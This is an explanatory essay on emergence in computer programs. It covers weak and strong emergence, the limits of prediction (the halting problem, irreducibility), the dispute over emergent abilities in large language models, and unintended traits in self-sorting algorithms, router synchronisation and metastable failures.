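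The philosopher Chalmers (1990), in the newsgroup posts *Thoughts on emergence*, first tried defining emergent properties as "interesting, non-obvious consequences" of lower-level ones. He concluded that emergence is partly a matter of psychology, and stopped looking for an objective property. But the computations of a program in COBOL, an old business language, are also non-obvious consequences of what the circuits do, and they don't seem very emergent, because programmers put the complexity in. Chalmers was happiest with a combination of two ideas. At its core, emergence is complex, interesting behaviour that comes from combining simple mechanisms in simple ways. More broadly, it includes interesting properties of a designed system that were not among the designer's goals.

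The limit of 35 users was one of Chalmers's examples. An operating system is too complicated to fit his narrower idea of emergence, but the limit fits the broader one because nobody aimed for 35. The broader idea is close to calling a trait unintended. ChatGPT's goblins fit it, while a language model's habit of answering French questions in French does not. On Chalmers's account, whether a trait is emergent can also depend on the observer. The fate of the R pentomino no longer surprises anyone who has read about it, but under Bedau's definition it is just as emergent as before.

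### Strong emergence

Bedau takes his definition of strong emergence from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, who set four conditions in 1994. An emergent property supervenes on the properties of the parts, so it can't differ unless something about the parts differs. None of the parts has the property itself. It is not a structural property, one that consists simply in the parts having certain properties and standing in certain relations. It also directly influences what the parts do, which is called downward causation.

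In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected. Gliders in Conway's Game of Life may surprise someone who knows only the game's rule, but they follow from the rule and the starting grid, so they are not strongly emergent.

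Strongly emergent behaviour would look like a version of Life in which cells near a glider regularly disobeyed the birth and death rule, in a way that depended on the glider as a whole. Someone who knew only that rule and the starting grid would make wrong predictions about individual cells. Chalmers finds laws of this sort coherent and thinks quantum measurement is the most likely place for them, but he knows of no certain example. A programmer could easily write such a version of Life, but the exception for gliders would then be an instruction in the program, so the cells' behaviour would still follow from the code.

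Bedau calls strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that recent philosophers, including O'Connor, all defend its scientific usefulness by citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them about 25 years old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* is more sympathetic, pointing out that new forces would not contradict the basic equations of physics, which leave open what forces there are. But it says clear evidence is lacking, and quotes the philosopher Brian McLaughlin, who says there is "not a scintilla" of evidence for such forces.

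### Why a program's behaviour leaves no room for it

Whatever is true of nature in general, there is a strong argument that nothing a program does is strongly emergent:

1. A program's instructions, current state and input together determine its next state, or at least the probability of each possible next state.
2. The hardware carries out these steps as specified.
3. The program's behaviour is the series of its outputs, and those outputs are parts of its successive states.
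4. Strongly emergent behaviour would require at least one step to depart from what the instructions, state and input determine.

The program therefore has no strongly emergent behaviour. A trait is a regularity across many outputs, so if each output follows from the program's steps, the regularity does too, even if nobody could derive it without running the program.

Ordinary software produces its "random" numbers with a fixed procedure from a starting value, so they are as determined as everything else in the program. If a device supplies truly random numbers, they count as external conditions, and the outputs follow from the program and those numbers.

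The second premise is about physical machines, so it needs evidence. *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2023) describes how chip makers try to ensure that it is true. Before manufacture, engineers use simulation and formal proof to check that the design will implement the intended computation. Afterwards, they test the physical chips. Let k be the series of states the computational theory prescribes, and k* the series the machine goes through, described at the same level. Verification aims to ensure that k* = k in every run, and a strongly emergent power that altered the computation would make them differ.

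Verification misses some errors. Kleiner and Ludwig reply that these are probably mostly random, whereas the effects of a higher-level power should be systematic. This is plausible but not conclusive, because engineers can't test a chip on every computation it will perform, and a strongly emergent effect might appear only in some complicated arrangement that they never tried. Such an effect would still produce a recurring discrepancy, which an engineer could look for by recording the states before and after a step and recomputing that step on its own. Without such a discrepancy, there is no reason to think that a program's surprising behaviour involves more than its ordinary steps.

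Quantum computers may be an exception. Kleiner and Ludwig point out that physicists disagree about what happens in a quantum measurement, so verifying a quantum computer might not rule out some effects that it rules out in a conventional chip.

### What the argument leaves undecided

The argument takes the program's inputs as given. Some traits, such as the call-blocking app's slowness with new callers, depend partly on people. If human minds had strongly emergent powers, those powers would help explain the input, and therefore the trait. The program would still respond to each call as its instructions specify.

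Kleiner and Ludwig call consciousness dynamically relevant if a system's states develop differently with it than they would without it. They argue that verified chips suppress any such difference, so if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems that run on them are not conscious. They don't claim to have proved that consciousness is dynamically relevant, but they support the idea by pointing out that experiments on consciousness rely on people's reports and brain signals, which would be useless as evidence if consciousness made no difference to them.

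Consciousness could affect how a system behaves without making a chip depart from its specification. Kleiner and Ludwig say that consciousness is dynamically relevant on the global workspace theory, which ties it to an architecture that shares information widely within a system, because a system with a workspace behaves differently from one without. But a program with such an architecture would also run differently from one without it, even if both followed their instructions exactly. If consciousness matters only in that way, chip verification does not prevent it from mattering. Their theorem also assumes that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation, which anyone who ties consciousness to the physical activity of the hardware would deny.

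Chalmers thinks that consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. He calls a system conscious if being that system feels like something from its own point of view. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. He also thinks we can coherently imagine a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness. In his view, further basic laws connect physical states with consciousness.

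This kind of strong emergence is compatible with all four premises. Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour, and a new quality could accompany a physical process without altering it. A running program might then produce the same outputs whether or not it had experiences. One difficulty with this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is that if experiences have no effects, they seem irrelevant even to people's beliefs that they have them.

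## Whether behaviour can be predicted without running the program

The difficulty of predicting a program's behaviour depends on whether the prediction concerns an exact output, a frequency, a trait, or a trait in a program that nobody has built yet. An opponent preparing for the chess program might want to know exactly what it will play on move nine tomorrow, how often it brings its queen out early, or whether that habit will persist against a kind of opponent it has never played. Its programmers may want to know whether next year's version will have the habit too.

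### Turing's challenge

Turing described a short program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the program's answer to a number nobody had tried.

Turing was answering an argument that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, but he thought that laws of behaviour might govern people without anyone having found them. If observation always revealed such laws, a thousand years should be enough to work out a small program. In that time an observer could collect about 16 billion replies from the program, which would cover fewer than two in every million of the 10^16 possible inputs (counting those that begin with zeros).

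In the challenge, the observer doesn't see the code. Anyone who had it could work out any reply on paper by slowly following the machine's steps. The observer must also predict exact replies. After a few minutes, she could predict general features, such as that the next reply would have sixteen figures and arrive within two seconds. If a few thousand replies showed that the last digits were evenly spread, she could also predict that about a tenth of future replies would end in 7.

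Turing drew a similar contrast using the differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what value the analyser would give for π, but it could give the right sort of answer by choosing at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, with 3.14 coming up 55% of the time. Someone questioning both machines would find it very hard to tell them apart.

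### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Even with the code, no general method can predict what every program will do. In 1936 Turing proved this for one simple question, whether a given program will ever stop when it runs on a given input.

Suppose a program H could always answer correctly whether a given program would stop on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop when fed its own text. If H answers yes, D loops for ever, and if H answers no, D stops. If we feed D its own text, it stops only if H answered that it wouldn't, and it runs for ever only if H answered that it would stop. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

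In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem states that if a property depends only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can determine, for every chess program, whether it brings its queen out early in at least one game, because such a checker could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether a program P stops on some input, we would write a chess program that first runs P on that input, ignores the result, and then plays with an early queen. If P never stops, the chess program never makes a move. We could therefore find out whether P stops by checking whether the chess program ever brings its queen out early.

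Both theorems rule out only a single algorithm that works for all programs, so we can still prove things about a particular program. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) points out in *Setting the Demons Loose* that many different algorithms could each make correct predictions for a broad range of programs and inputs. A programmer may be able to prove from the code that the call-blocking app never refuses a number missing from its blacklist. An engineer can calculate in advance how many operations a language model will need for its next token, and so knows that the computation will finish. We can even build a checker for all programs if we let it sometimes answer "don't know".

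The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with finite memory and no further input must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. In principle, we could find out which by running it for as many steps as it has possible states. This is impractical for the Manchester computer, which has 2^165,000 states, but the obstacle is the amount of computation rather than the halting problem.

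### Computational irreducibility

We can always find out what state a program reaches at step n by running it for n steps. Stephen Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that some processes have no quicker way, a property he calls computational irreducibility. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) describes such behaviour as totally deterministic but impossible to predict without simulating it, and argues that this makes emergence objective, with no need to mention an observer.

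Wolfram worked with rows of black and white cells, in which each cell takes its colour from the three nearest cells in the row above. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Some rules soon produce a uniform or repeating pattern, which is easy to predict. Wolfram claims that the others, whose patterns look random or mix randomness with order, are irreducible, meaning that no method can predict them faster than running them. One of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation if it starts from the right row, so the halting problem applies to it. Wolfram conjectures that the same is true of every process that does not settle down or repeat, but Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that Wolfram gives no formal proof of irreducibility.

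A random-looking pattern is poor evidence that a program's behaviour cannot be predicted without running it. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example of a random-looking rule is rule 90, under which a cell turns black if exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black. On an unlimited row, a cell is black after 1,024 steps if exactly one of the starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black, so its colour can be found without calculating the rows in between. The same shortcut works for any number of steps that is a power of two.

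Zwirn makes "no quicker way" precise by comparing how the number of operations grows with n, the number of steps. Suppose a single bacterium divides in two, and all its descendants do the same in every generation. Counting generation n by adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 2^n − 1 additions, or 1,048,575 for the twentieth generation. Doubling the total each time takes 20 steps. Calculating 2^20 by repeated squaring takes only five multiplications and skips most of the generations. Zwirn calls a process irreducible if no other method can reach the state at step n with a slower-growing number of operations, and if every other method must pass through close approximations of all the earlier states. Doubling fails the first condition because repeated squaring needs a number of operations that grows more slowly with n.

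### Exact answers and approximate ones

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only for someone who demands perfect precision, an unlimited time span or a method that covers every case. Zwirn's first condition, for instance, concerns how the number of operations grows as n becomes very large. Two methods can have the same growth rate even if one takes half as many operations at every n, and the faster method can then predict the slower one's result.

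An approximate prediction can also take far less computation than an exact one. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld merged neighbouring cells of Wolfram's patterns into larger ones to get a less detailed description. They found that, at this level of detail, some patterns from irreducible rules follow a simpler rule that is easy to predict. For rule 110, Tabatabaei Ghomi's example of a simpler rule is rule 0, under which every cell turns white at the next step. That prediction is easy partly because so little is left to predict, so a coarse description is useful only if it keeps something people want to know.

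Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that prediction comes in degrees. Weather forecasters use the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the probabilities they gave and what happened. With two possible outcomes, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. Suppose the chess program brings its queen out early in 90% of its games. Without calculating any moves, an opponent who gives the early queen a probability of 0.9 before every game will score about 0.18 in the long run, while someone who always says 50% will score 0.5.

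He concludes that accounts of emergence like Bedau's face a dilemma. If "unpredictable" means impossible to predict with perfect accuracy, then every natural phenomenon is emergent, because no real prediction is perfect. If it means something weaker, irreducibility no longer guarantees unpredictability.

The first half of this dilemma is less of a problem for programs than for the weather. A program has exact states and no measurement error, so its behaviour can sometimes be predicted perfectly. Irreducibility therefore marks a real difference among programs, like the one between a glider and the R pentomino in the Game of Life. The second half of the dilemma does apply to programs, because people who ask about a trait seldom want exact outputs.

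A trait is a coarse property, since the same habit can appear in many different games or conversations. Coarse properties are often easier to predict than exact behaviour, but not always. Whether a program ever stops is a yes-or-no question, yet no general method can answer it for every program. Traits are easier to predict mainly because they describe what usually happens and allow exceptions.

We can predict how often a behaviour will occur by running the program on a random sample of inputs, as with Bedau's random grids. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the program's size. However, this method can miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour never occurs in 1,000 random runs, its true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 300,000 occurrences in 100 million uses.

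The sample also has to come from the same range of situations as the future cases. Predicting a trait can take more than a sample, because the untested situations may differ in kind from the tested ones. No number of games against strong players would show how the four versions of the chess program differ against weak ones, but someone who knew how each version worked could predict the difference. Irreducibility doesn't prevent this, because the prediction requires knowing only which part of the program produces the habit, not every move.

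### Sudden abilities in larger models

Nobody can observe the behaviour of a program that hasn't been built, so a forecast has to rely on other programs. For developers of language models, scaling laws were a promising basis for such forecasts. These are formulas, fitted to smaller models, in which the loss falls smoothly as models grow and train on more data. Particular abilities did not seem to follow such smooth curves. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models could not have predicted it.

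Three-digit addition became a standard example of an ability that improves sharply with model size. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Experts also misjudged the effect of making models larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

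Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mainly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, which rises smoothly with the model's size. If an answer has L tokens and counts only when all are right, accuracy is roughly p^L. For a ten-token answer, accuracy is about 0.001 when p is 0.5, 0.11 when p is 0.8, and 0.60 when p is 0.95. Over the same range, the average number of wrong tokens falls from 5 to 2 to 0.5, with no sudden change.

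The weakest of these three models would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, so it would seem to lack the ability. On 10,000 questions it would get about ten right. When Schaeffer and colleagues enlarged their arithmetic tests, every GPT-3 model they tried did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps under the second method, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

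The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. The jump in accuracy still matters even if a smoother score doesn't show it, because someone who needs a correct sum has little use for one with two wrong digits. Their argument is against the claim that nobody could have predicted the jump. A developer who had measured p in the smaller models could have extended that trend and calculated the accuracy.

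Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring might hide gradual progress, and found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even among models that scored near chance. They thought this explained the sudden jumps only partly at best, because some tasks, including one on French-to-English translation, jumped even under scores that give partial credit. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also question the smoother measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used for arithmetic, which counts wrong tokens. A model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724 may have only one token wrong, but it is off by 7,000.

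### Chance and thresholds

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the dispute as one between sudden abilities and misleading scores. Other recent work suggests that both sides left something out. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, point out that scaling curves usually show one training run at each model size. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using the same data and settings but different random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

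The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A curve based on one run per size could still jump suddenly if one model came from the failing group and the next from the successful one. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure based on the loss, so the scoring method had not created them. There was also a real threshold at three layers, below which no model managed the longer sums, but models had to be well above it before most runs succeeded.

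Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it. They took a model with half a billion weights, replaced its last layers with random ones, and trained it further with 80 different seeds. When a tenth of the training data consisted of multiple-choice questions, some of the 80 models learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. A model three times the size learned the format with every seed. This is a modest ability, and partly retraining a model is not the same as training one from scratch, but the result suggests that a developer can sometimes forecast only the probability that a new model will have an ability. Average scores can also mislead. In an invented example where 30% of runs reach 80% accuracy and the rest score zero, the mean is 24%, although no run scores close to that.

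A sudden change can also be predictable. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues, who mixed a small set of invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain proportion, the model memorised almost none of the biographies, even after each fact had appeared thousands of times. Above it, learning increased sharply. How often a fact had to appear before a model started to learn it fell with the model's size according to a simple power law, so a developer could estimate the threshold in advance.

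The loss, which developers extrapolate, is a less reliable guide to behaviour on its own. Du and colleagues, in another study that the survey covers, trained models of three sizes and found that performance on several tests stayed near chance until the loss fell below a particular value, whatever the model's size. But Elhady and colleagues later trained two versions of one model on a new language, mixing some English into the training text for one of them. The two versions had almost the same loss on text in the new language, yet their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points.

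### Emergence as a shorter description

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) call a system emergent only when it has reorganised itself so that a few coarse variables are enough to predict what it does. Engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and total mass, for example, without following each molecule. Krakauer and colleagues think the shape of the curves doesn't settle whether a system is emergent. A half-written program may do nothing useful until somebody adds the last loop, and then work perfectly, but nobody would call the result emergent.

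For a language model, this would mean finding variables inside the network that explain an ability and can be used to predict it without the individual weights. Test scores alone can't show that such variables exist. Krakauer and colleagues are especially cautious because training adjusts every weight to fit an enormous body of human text, which may in effect program impressive abilities into the model.

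Krakauer and colleagues' best-known candidate for emergence is a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Those researchers found a representation of the board in the model's activations, although the training data never showed the board. Krakauer and colleagues still hesitate to call this emergent, both because a later study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb and because they see only weak evidence that the model uses it to choose moves. According to Berti and colleagues, researchers have yet to test most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list against this standard.

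This use of "emergent" is nearly the opposite of Bedau's. He applied the term to behaviour that can't be predicted without simulation, while Krakauer and colleagues require a shorter description that still predicts the behaviour. The same program can meet both definitions if its exact states can be derived only by simulation but its general behaviour follows from a few variables.

Most of this work concerns abilities, which developers test at every model size. An unprogrammed trait is harder to forecast this way because researchers must think to measure it before they have a trend to extend. OpenAI noticed the rise in mentions of goblins only after it had launched GPT-5.1, and standard tests of arithmetic or translation would not have revealed it. Researchers can also look in the training data for signs that a trait will emerge.

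## Unprogrammed behaviour in rule-based software

The cause of an unprogrammed trait should be easiest to find in a rule-based program, because anyone can read the rules. Finding it still takes work when the trait depends on interactions among many parts. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, studied sorting algorithms, which put a list of numbers in order. These algorithms are a few lines long and students have worked through them for decades, so no mechanism could be hidden in them. Levin is a biologist who studies how bodies take shape. A tadpole with scrambled facial features rearranges them as it turns into a frog, and the researchers wanted a very simple model of parts that put themselves in order.

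### Numbers that sort themselves

An ordinary sorting program has one procedure that moves the numbers around. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number its own copy of a rule, and called each number a cell. A typical list had 100 cells in random order. They adapted three textbook methods:

- Under the bubble rule, a cell compares itself with both neighbours. It swaps with the left one if its own value is smaller, or with the right one if its own value is larger.
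- Under the insertion rule, a cell can swap only with its left neighbour. It does so if its own value is smaller and all the cells to its left are already in order.
- Under the selection rule, a cell has a target position, which starts at the left end of the list. If the cell in that position has a larger value, the two swap. If it has a smaller value, the target moves one place to the right.

Lists sort themselves under all three rules. The researchers then froze some of the cells. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can swap with it. An immovable one stays where it is. No rule has a step that checks whether a swap took place.

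Lists with frozen cells often ended up imperfectly sorted, but they had fewer neighbours in the wrong order than the ordinary programs left under the same conditions. This tolerance of damage isn't written into any of the rules. For the bubble rule, we can calculate its extent without running the program. Cells swap only with their neighbours, so nothing gets past a frozen cell, and the numbers on each side of it are sorted separately. If k cells lie to its left, the largest of them ends up next to it. The two are in the right order only if the frozen cell is larger than all k, which has a probability of 1/(k + 1). The same argument applies on the right.

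If the frozen cell is equally likely to be anywhere in a list of 100, the expected number of errors is 2(1 − H/100) ≈ 1.90, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.19. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 1.91 over 100 runs. Similar calculations for two and three frozen cells give 3.67 and 5.35, and they measured 3.72 and 5.37. Although this trait isn't written into the code, it isn't weakly emergent, because a short calculation predicts it without a simulation.

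### Backtracking

Zhang and colleagues were more interested in what they call delayed gratification, moving away from a goal for a while to get closer to it later. They follow the psychologist William James, who contrasted creatures that can do this with two magnets separated by a piece of wood, which never move around it.

To measure it, they recorded "sortedness", the percentage of cells in the right order. This starts at about 50 in a random list and rises towards 100, with occasional falls. The score is the gain after each fall divided by the size of the fall. For example, if sortedness drops from 60 to 56 and then climbs to 62, the score is 6/4, or 1.5.

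Under the bubble rule, the average score was 0.24 with no frozen cells, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. Under the insertion rule, the average rose from 1.10 to 1.19, and under the selection rule there was no clear trend. A random walker also sometimes moves away from its goal, but Zhang and colleagues argue that its scores would not rise with the number of obstacles. They conclude that the bubble and insertion lists backtrack in response to their circumstances.

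The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. A higher score means that the gains were larger relative to the preceding falls, not that there was more backtracking. The ordinary bubble and insertion programs showed the same trend, so it doesn't depend on giving each number its own rule. Backtracking also occurred when there were no frozen cells to go around.

For example, in the list 2, 4, 1, 3, only one pair of neighbours is in the wrong order, the 4 and the 1. The bubble rule swaps them, which gives 2, 1, 4, 3, where two pairs are in the wrong order. Sortedness has fallen, although the swap was correct and nothing blocked it.

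Another way to measure progress is to count every pair in the wrong order, whether or not the two numbers are neighbours. The first list has three such pairs (2 and 1, 4 and 1, 4 and 3) and the second has two. Under the bubble and insertion rules, each swap corrects one pair of neighbours and doesn't change the order of any other pair, so the count always falls by exactly one. The lists never go backwards by this measure, with or without frozen cells, so the backtracking comes from using sortedness to measure progress.

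The same count predicts how many swaps sorting takes. A list of 100 different numbers contains 4,950 pairs, and in a random list half of them, or 2,475, will be in the wrong order on average. Bubble cells, insertion cells or any mixture of the two should therefore need about 2,475 swaps. Zhang and colleagues measured averages of 2,449 for bubble cells, 2,483 for insertion cells and 2,476 for the mixture.

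In their illustration of going around an obstacle, a cell with the value 3 can't move into third place because of a frozen cell. It takes fourth place instead, which lowers sortedness until other cells have moved. The cell seems to be following the selection rule, which is the only rule with target positions and the one that showed no trend. Going around the obstacle is also close to a programmed behaviour, since the selection rule already has an instruction to try the next position along. Bubble cells don't go around obstacles. They swap with a movable frozen cell as they would with any other cell, and they never get past an immovable one.

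### Clustering by rule

Because each cell had its own rule, Zhang and colleagues could assign two different rules at random to the cells of one list. The mixed lists still sorted themselves. During sorting, the share of neighbouring cells that followed the same rule rose from about 0.5, then fell back to it. The share started there because the rules were assigned at random, and ended there because a cell's final place depends only on its value.

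In the comparison runs, the two groups of cells in each list had different labels but identical rules. The table gives the highest share in each case.

| Mixture | Different rules | Identical rules | When the mixed list peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 42% of the way through |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 21% |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 19% |

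The lists with identical rules probably exceed 0.5 because these are peak values, and a share that fluctuates around 0.5 for thousands of steps will at some point be well above it. The effect sizes are therefore the differences between the two columns, which are 0.07, 0.04 and 0.12. With 100 runs of each kind, even the smallest is unlikely to be due to chance.

By Dennett's compression test, the pattern is real but faint. Listing which of two rules each of 100 cells follows takes 100 bits. Recording where the rule changes takes about 86 bits when 72% of neighbours match, and about 93 when 65% match, the peak for lists with identical rules.

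Differences in speed can make cells cluster even if no cell has any information about its own rule or its neighbour's. If cyclists and walkers set off together along a road, the cyclists will soon have mostly other cyclists around them, even if nobody pays attention to how anyone else is travelling. The cells also differ in speed, since a list of selection cells needs about 1,100 swaps, less than half as many as a bubble or insertion list. The cells' lack of information therefore doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' claim that nobody could have predicted the clustering in advance.

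Zhang and colleagues consider this explanation themselves. They hypothesize that cells with the faster rule reach their places first and form groups, which break up when the slower cells catch up. They tested this with lists containing ten cells of each value from 1 to 10, in which a group of 5s that all follow the same rule could stay together even after sorting. The clustering lasted to the end in both mixtures that included selection cells, with final shares of 0.65 (with bubble) and 0.70 (with insertion). In the mixture of bubble and insertion cells, which are about equally fast, it peaked at 0.63 early in the run and then declined. The researchers accept that differences in speed can explain these results.

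Speed in this sense does not explain why bubble and insertion cells cluster. Both need the same number of swaps, but a bubble cell can move at once, while an insertion cell has to wait until everything to its left is in order. This difference in timing might account for the remaining 0.04. A more direct test would be to slow down the selection cells until they moved at the same rate as the other kind. If the clustering disappeared, speed would be the cause. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this.

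They also suggest that the clustering "aims" for a particular level, such as 0.69, but a result can keep recurring without being a target. A better test would be to break up the clusters halfway through a run and see whether they form again at the same level. Bedau and Seymour disturbed their own system in a similar way by scrambling their agents' genes.

### Whether the lists are deterministic

Zhang and colleagues find it significant that backtracking appeared in algorithms with no randomness. Each cell's rule is deterministic, but the cells run as separate threads, which are streams of instructions that a computer executes side by side. The operating system schedules the threads in an order that depends on what else the computer is doing. Unless the program fixes this order, the same starting list can go through different swaps on different runs. In Bedau's terms, the order of the threads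 is an external condition.

This does not affect the final order or the number of swaps when a list of different numbers is sorted by bubble or insertion sort. But it can change the path between start and finish, which the backtracking scores and the clustering both measure. The objection does not undermine the backtracking result, because the ordinary programs carry out their steps one at a time and also backtrack. It applies more strongly to the clustering, because if speed is the cause, the operating system helps determine how fast each cell acts. Someone repeating the experiment could settle the matter by running the cells in a fixed order, and then in several random orders with recorded seeds.

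### Criticism and attempts at replication

Little criticism has appeared in print. In March 2026 a forum post by vladiim, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, took up a complaint by the podcaster Brett Hall. The argument is that once each number acts on its own rule, the researchers are studying a many-agent simulation rather than the classical algorithms, and that everyone has known since Conway's Game of Life that simple local rules can produce complicated patterns. The argument is right about the clustering, which can't occur in a program with a single procedure, but it doesn't apply to the backtracking. It also doesn't explain why agents with different rules separate, or why one mixture shows three times the effect of another.

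Others have tried to repeat the work but have tested little of it. *Truth Bubbles*, a web page that applies the method to radix sort (which sorts numbers digit by digit), reports high scores for delayed gratification but warns that its lists of 16 numbers may be too small. An unofficial browser demonstration, *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, mixes cells that sort upwards with cells that sort downwards. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which the lists settled without becoming fully sorted. The demonstration doesn't test whether cells cluster when they share a goal and differ only in method.

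Levin has asked whether the clustering could be a "hidden motivation". In *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, he suggests that a cell might favour neighbours with its own rule because they are more predictable. Friston, a neuroscientist who describes self-organising systems as if they minimised surprise, was willing to describe the clustering that way but called his own answer deflationary. He said that the mathematics only describes what the system does, and that the system acquires a purpose "only in conversation". Zhang and colleagues also say that everything in the lists is in some way a consequence of the rules. The speed hypothesis has an advantage over the preference explanation because it predicted which mixtures would stay clustered.

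### Routers that fall into step

The sorting lists are a laboratory model, and clustering among their cells does no harm. Engineers have also encountered unprogrammed traits in working systems, where they had to find the cause to remove the trait.

Routers pass data across a network. Under some protocols, each router sends its neighbours an update about the routes it knows roughly every 30 seconds. Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, showed that these updates can gradually synchronise until all the routers send at once, even though the routers start up at different times and nothing in the software coordinates the updates.

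Lecture slides from the University of Michigan describe a test in which researchers sent 1,000 short messages, one a second, between Berkeley and MIT. The first sign of the problem was that messages went missing at regular intervals, which suggested something periodic inside the network. Traffic records from such networks showed that nearly all the routers sent their updates at almost the same moment, which overloaded their processors.

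The routers fell into step because each one restarted its timer only after sending its own update and processing any others that had arrived in the meantime. Suppose each update takes a tenth of a second to process, and two routers' timers run out less than a tenth of a second apart. Both routers then have two updates to process, so they finish together, start their next 30 seconds together, and stay in step from then on.

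A group like this also picks up others. A router on its own repeats its cycle every 30.1 seconds, but five routers in step have five updates to process, so their cycle takes 30.5 seconds. In every round, the group falls 0.4 seconds further behind the single router. If that router's timer runs out 10 seconds after theirs, the group will reach it after 25 rounds, or about 13 minutes, and absorb it. The cycle of the larger group is then longer still. (These timings are invented, but the mechanism is the one that Floyd and Jacobson studied.)

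Floyd and Jacobson found from simulations and mathematical analysis that, in general, adding a single router turns completely unsynchronised traffic into completely synchronised traffic. A network operator who added routers one by one would therefore see no gradual deterioration beforehand, and the last router would seem to be the cause although it ran the same software as the rest.

Making the timing random prevents this synchronisation. If each router waits for a random time between, say, 15 and 45 seconds, two routers that coincide in one round will usually be several seconds apart in the next. The random variation has to be large compared with the processing time, because if it were only a few thousandths of a second, the two routers would still overlap and finish together again. A related problem occurs in a later protocol, where bursts of messages can overlap and overflow a router's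 memory. In *Some Synchronization Issues in OSPF Routing*, Bouillard, Jard and Junier studied a different remedy for it, looking for the best initial delays to keep the flows out of step.

Nobody wrote or intended this trait, and engineers explained it without supposing that the routers had any tendency to seek each other out. They could also use the explanation to work out what to change. Replacing the router that triggered the behaviour, or buying faster processors for a few routers, would not have removed the cause.

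### Failures that outlast their trigger

In the simplest case of the 35-user limit, the computer recovers as soon as the thirty-sixth user logs off. Some systems don't recover this way. In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) reviewed a decade of experience with very large computer systems and identified a class of outages that continue after their trigger is gone. These failures can occur without broken hardware, wrong settings or bugs. Often the root cause is a feature that makes the system more efficient or reliable.

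Retrying is a feature of this kind. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If a request gets no answer in time, the user's software sends it once more. This is sensible for each user, because most failures are brief. But if the service stops for ten seconds, thousands of requests are waiting when it comes back, and new ones have to wait so long that they time out. The users' software sends each of these again, so the service now receives 1,400 requests a second, more than it can handle. It stays overloaded even though the original interruption is over, and it spends much of its time answering requests whose senders have already given up.

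Engineers can end the loop by switching off the retries, which brings the load back to 700 requests a second, or by turning users away. If they turn users away, they have to cut original requests below 500 a second before the service can clear its backlog, because every failing request arrives twice. Between 500 and 1,000 original requests a second, the service can either run normally or stay stuck, depending on what has happened to it recently. A power cut, a sudden rush of users or a faulty update could have triggered the same loop.

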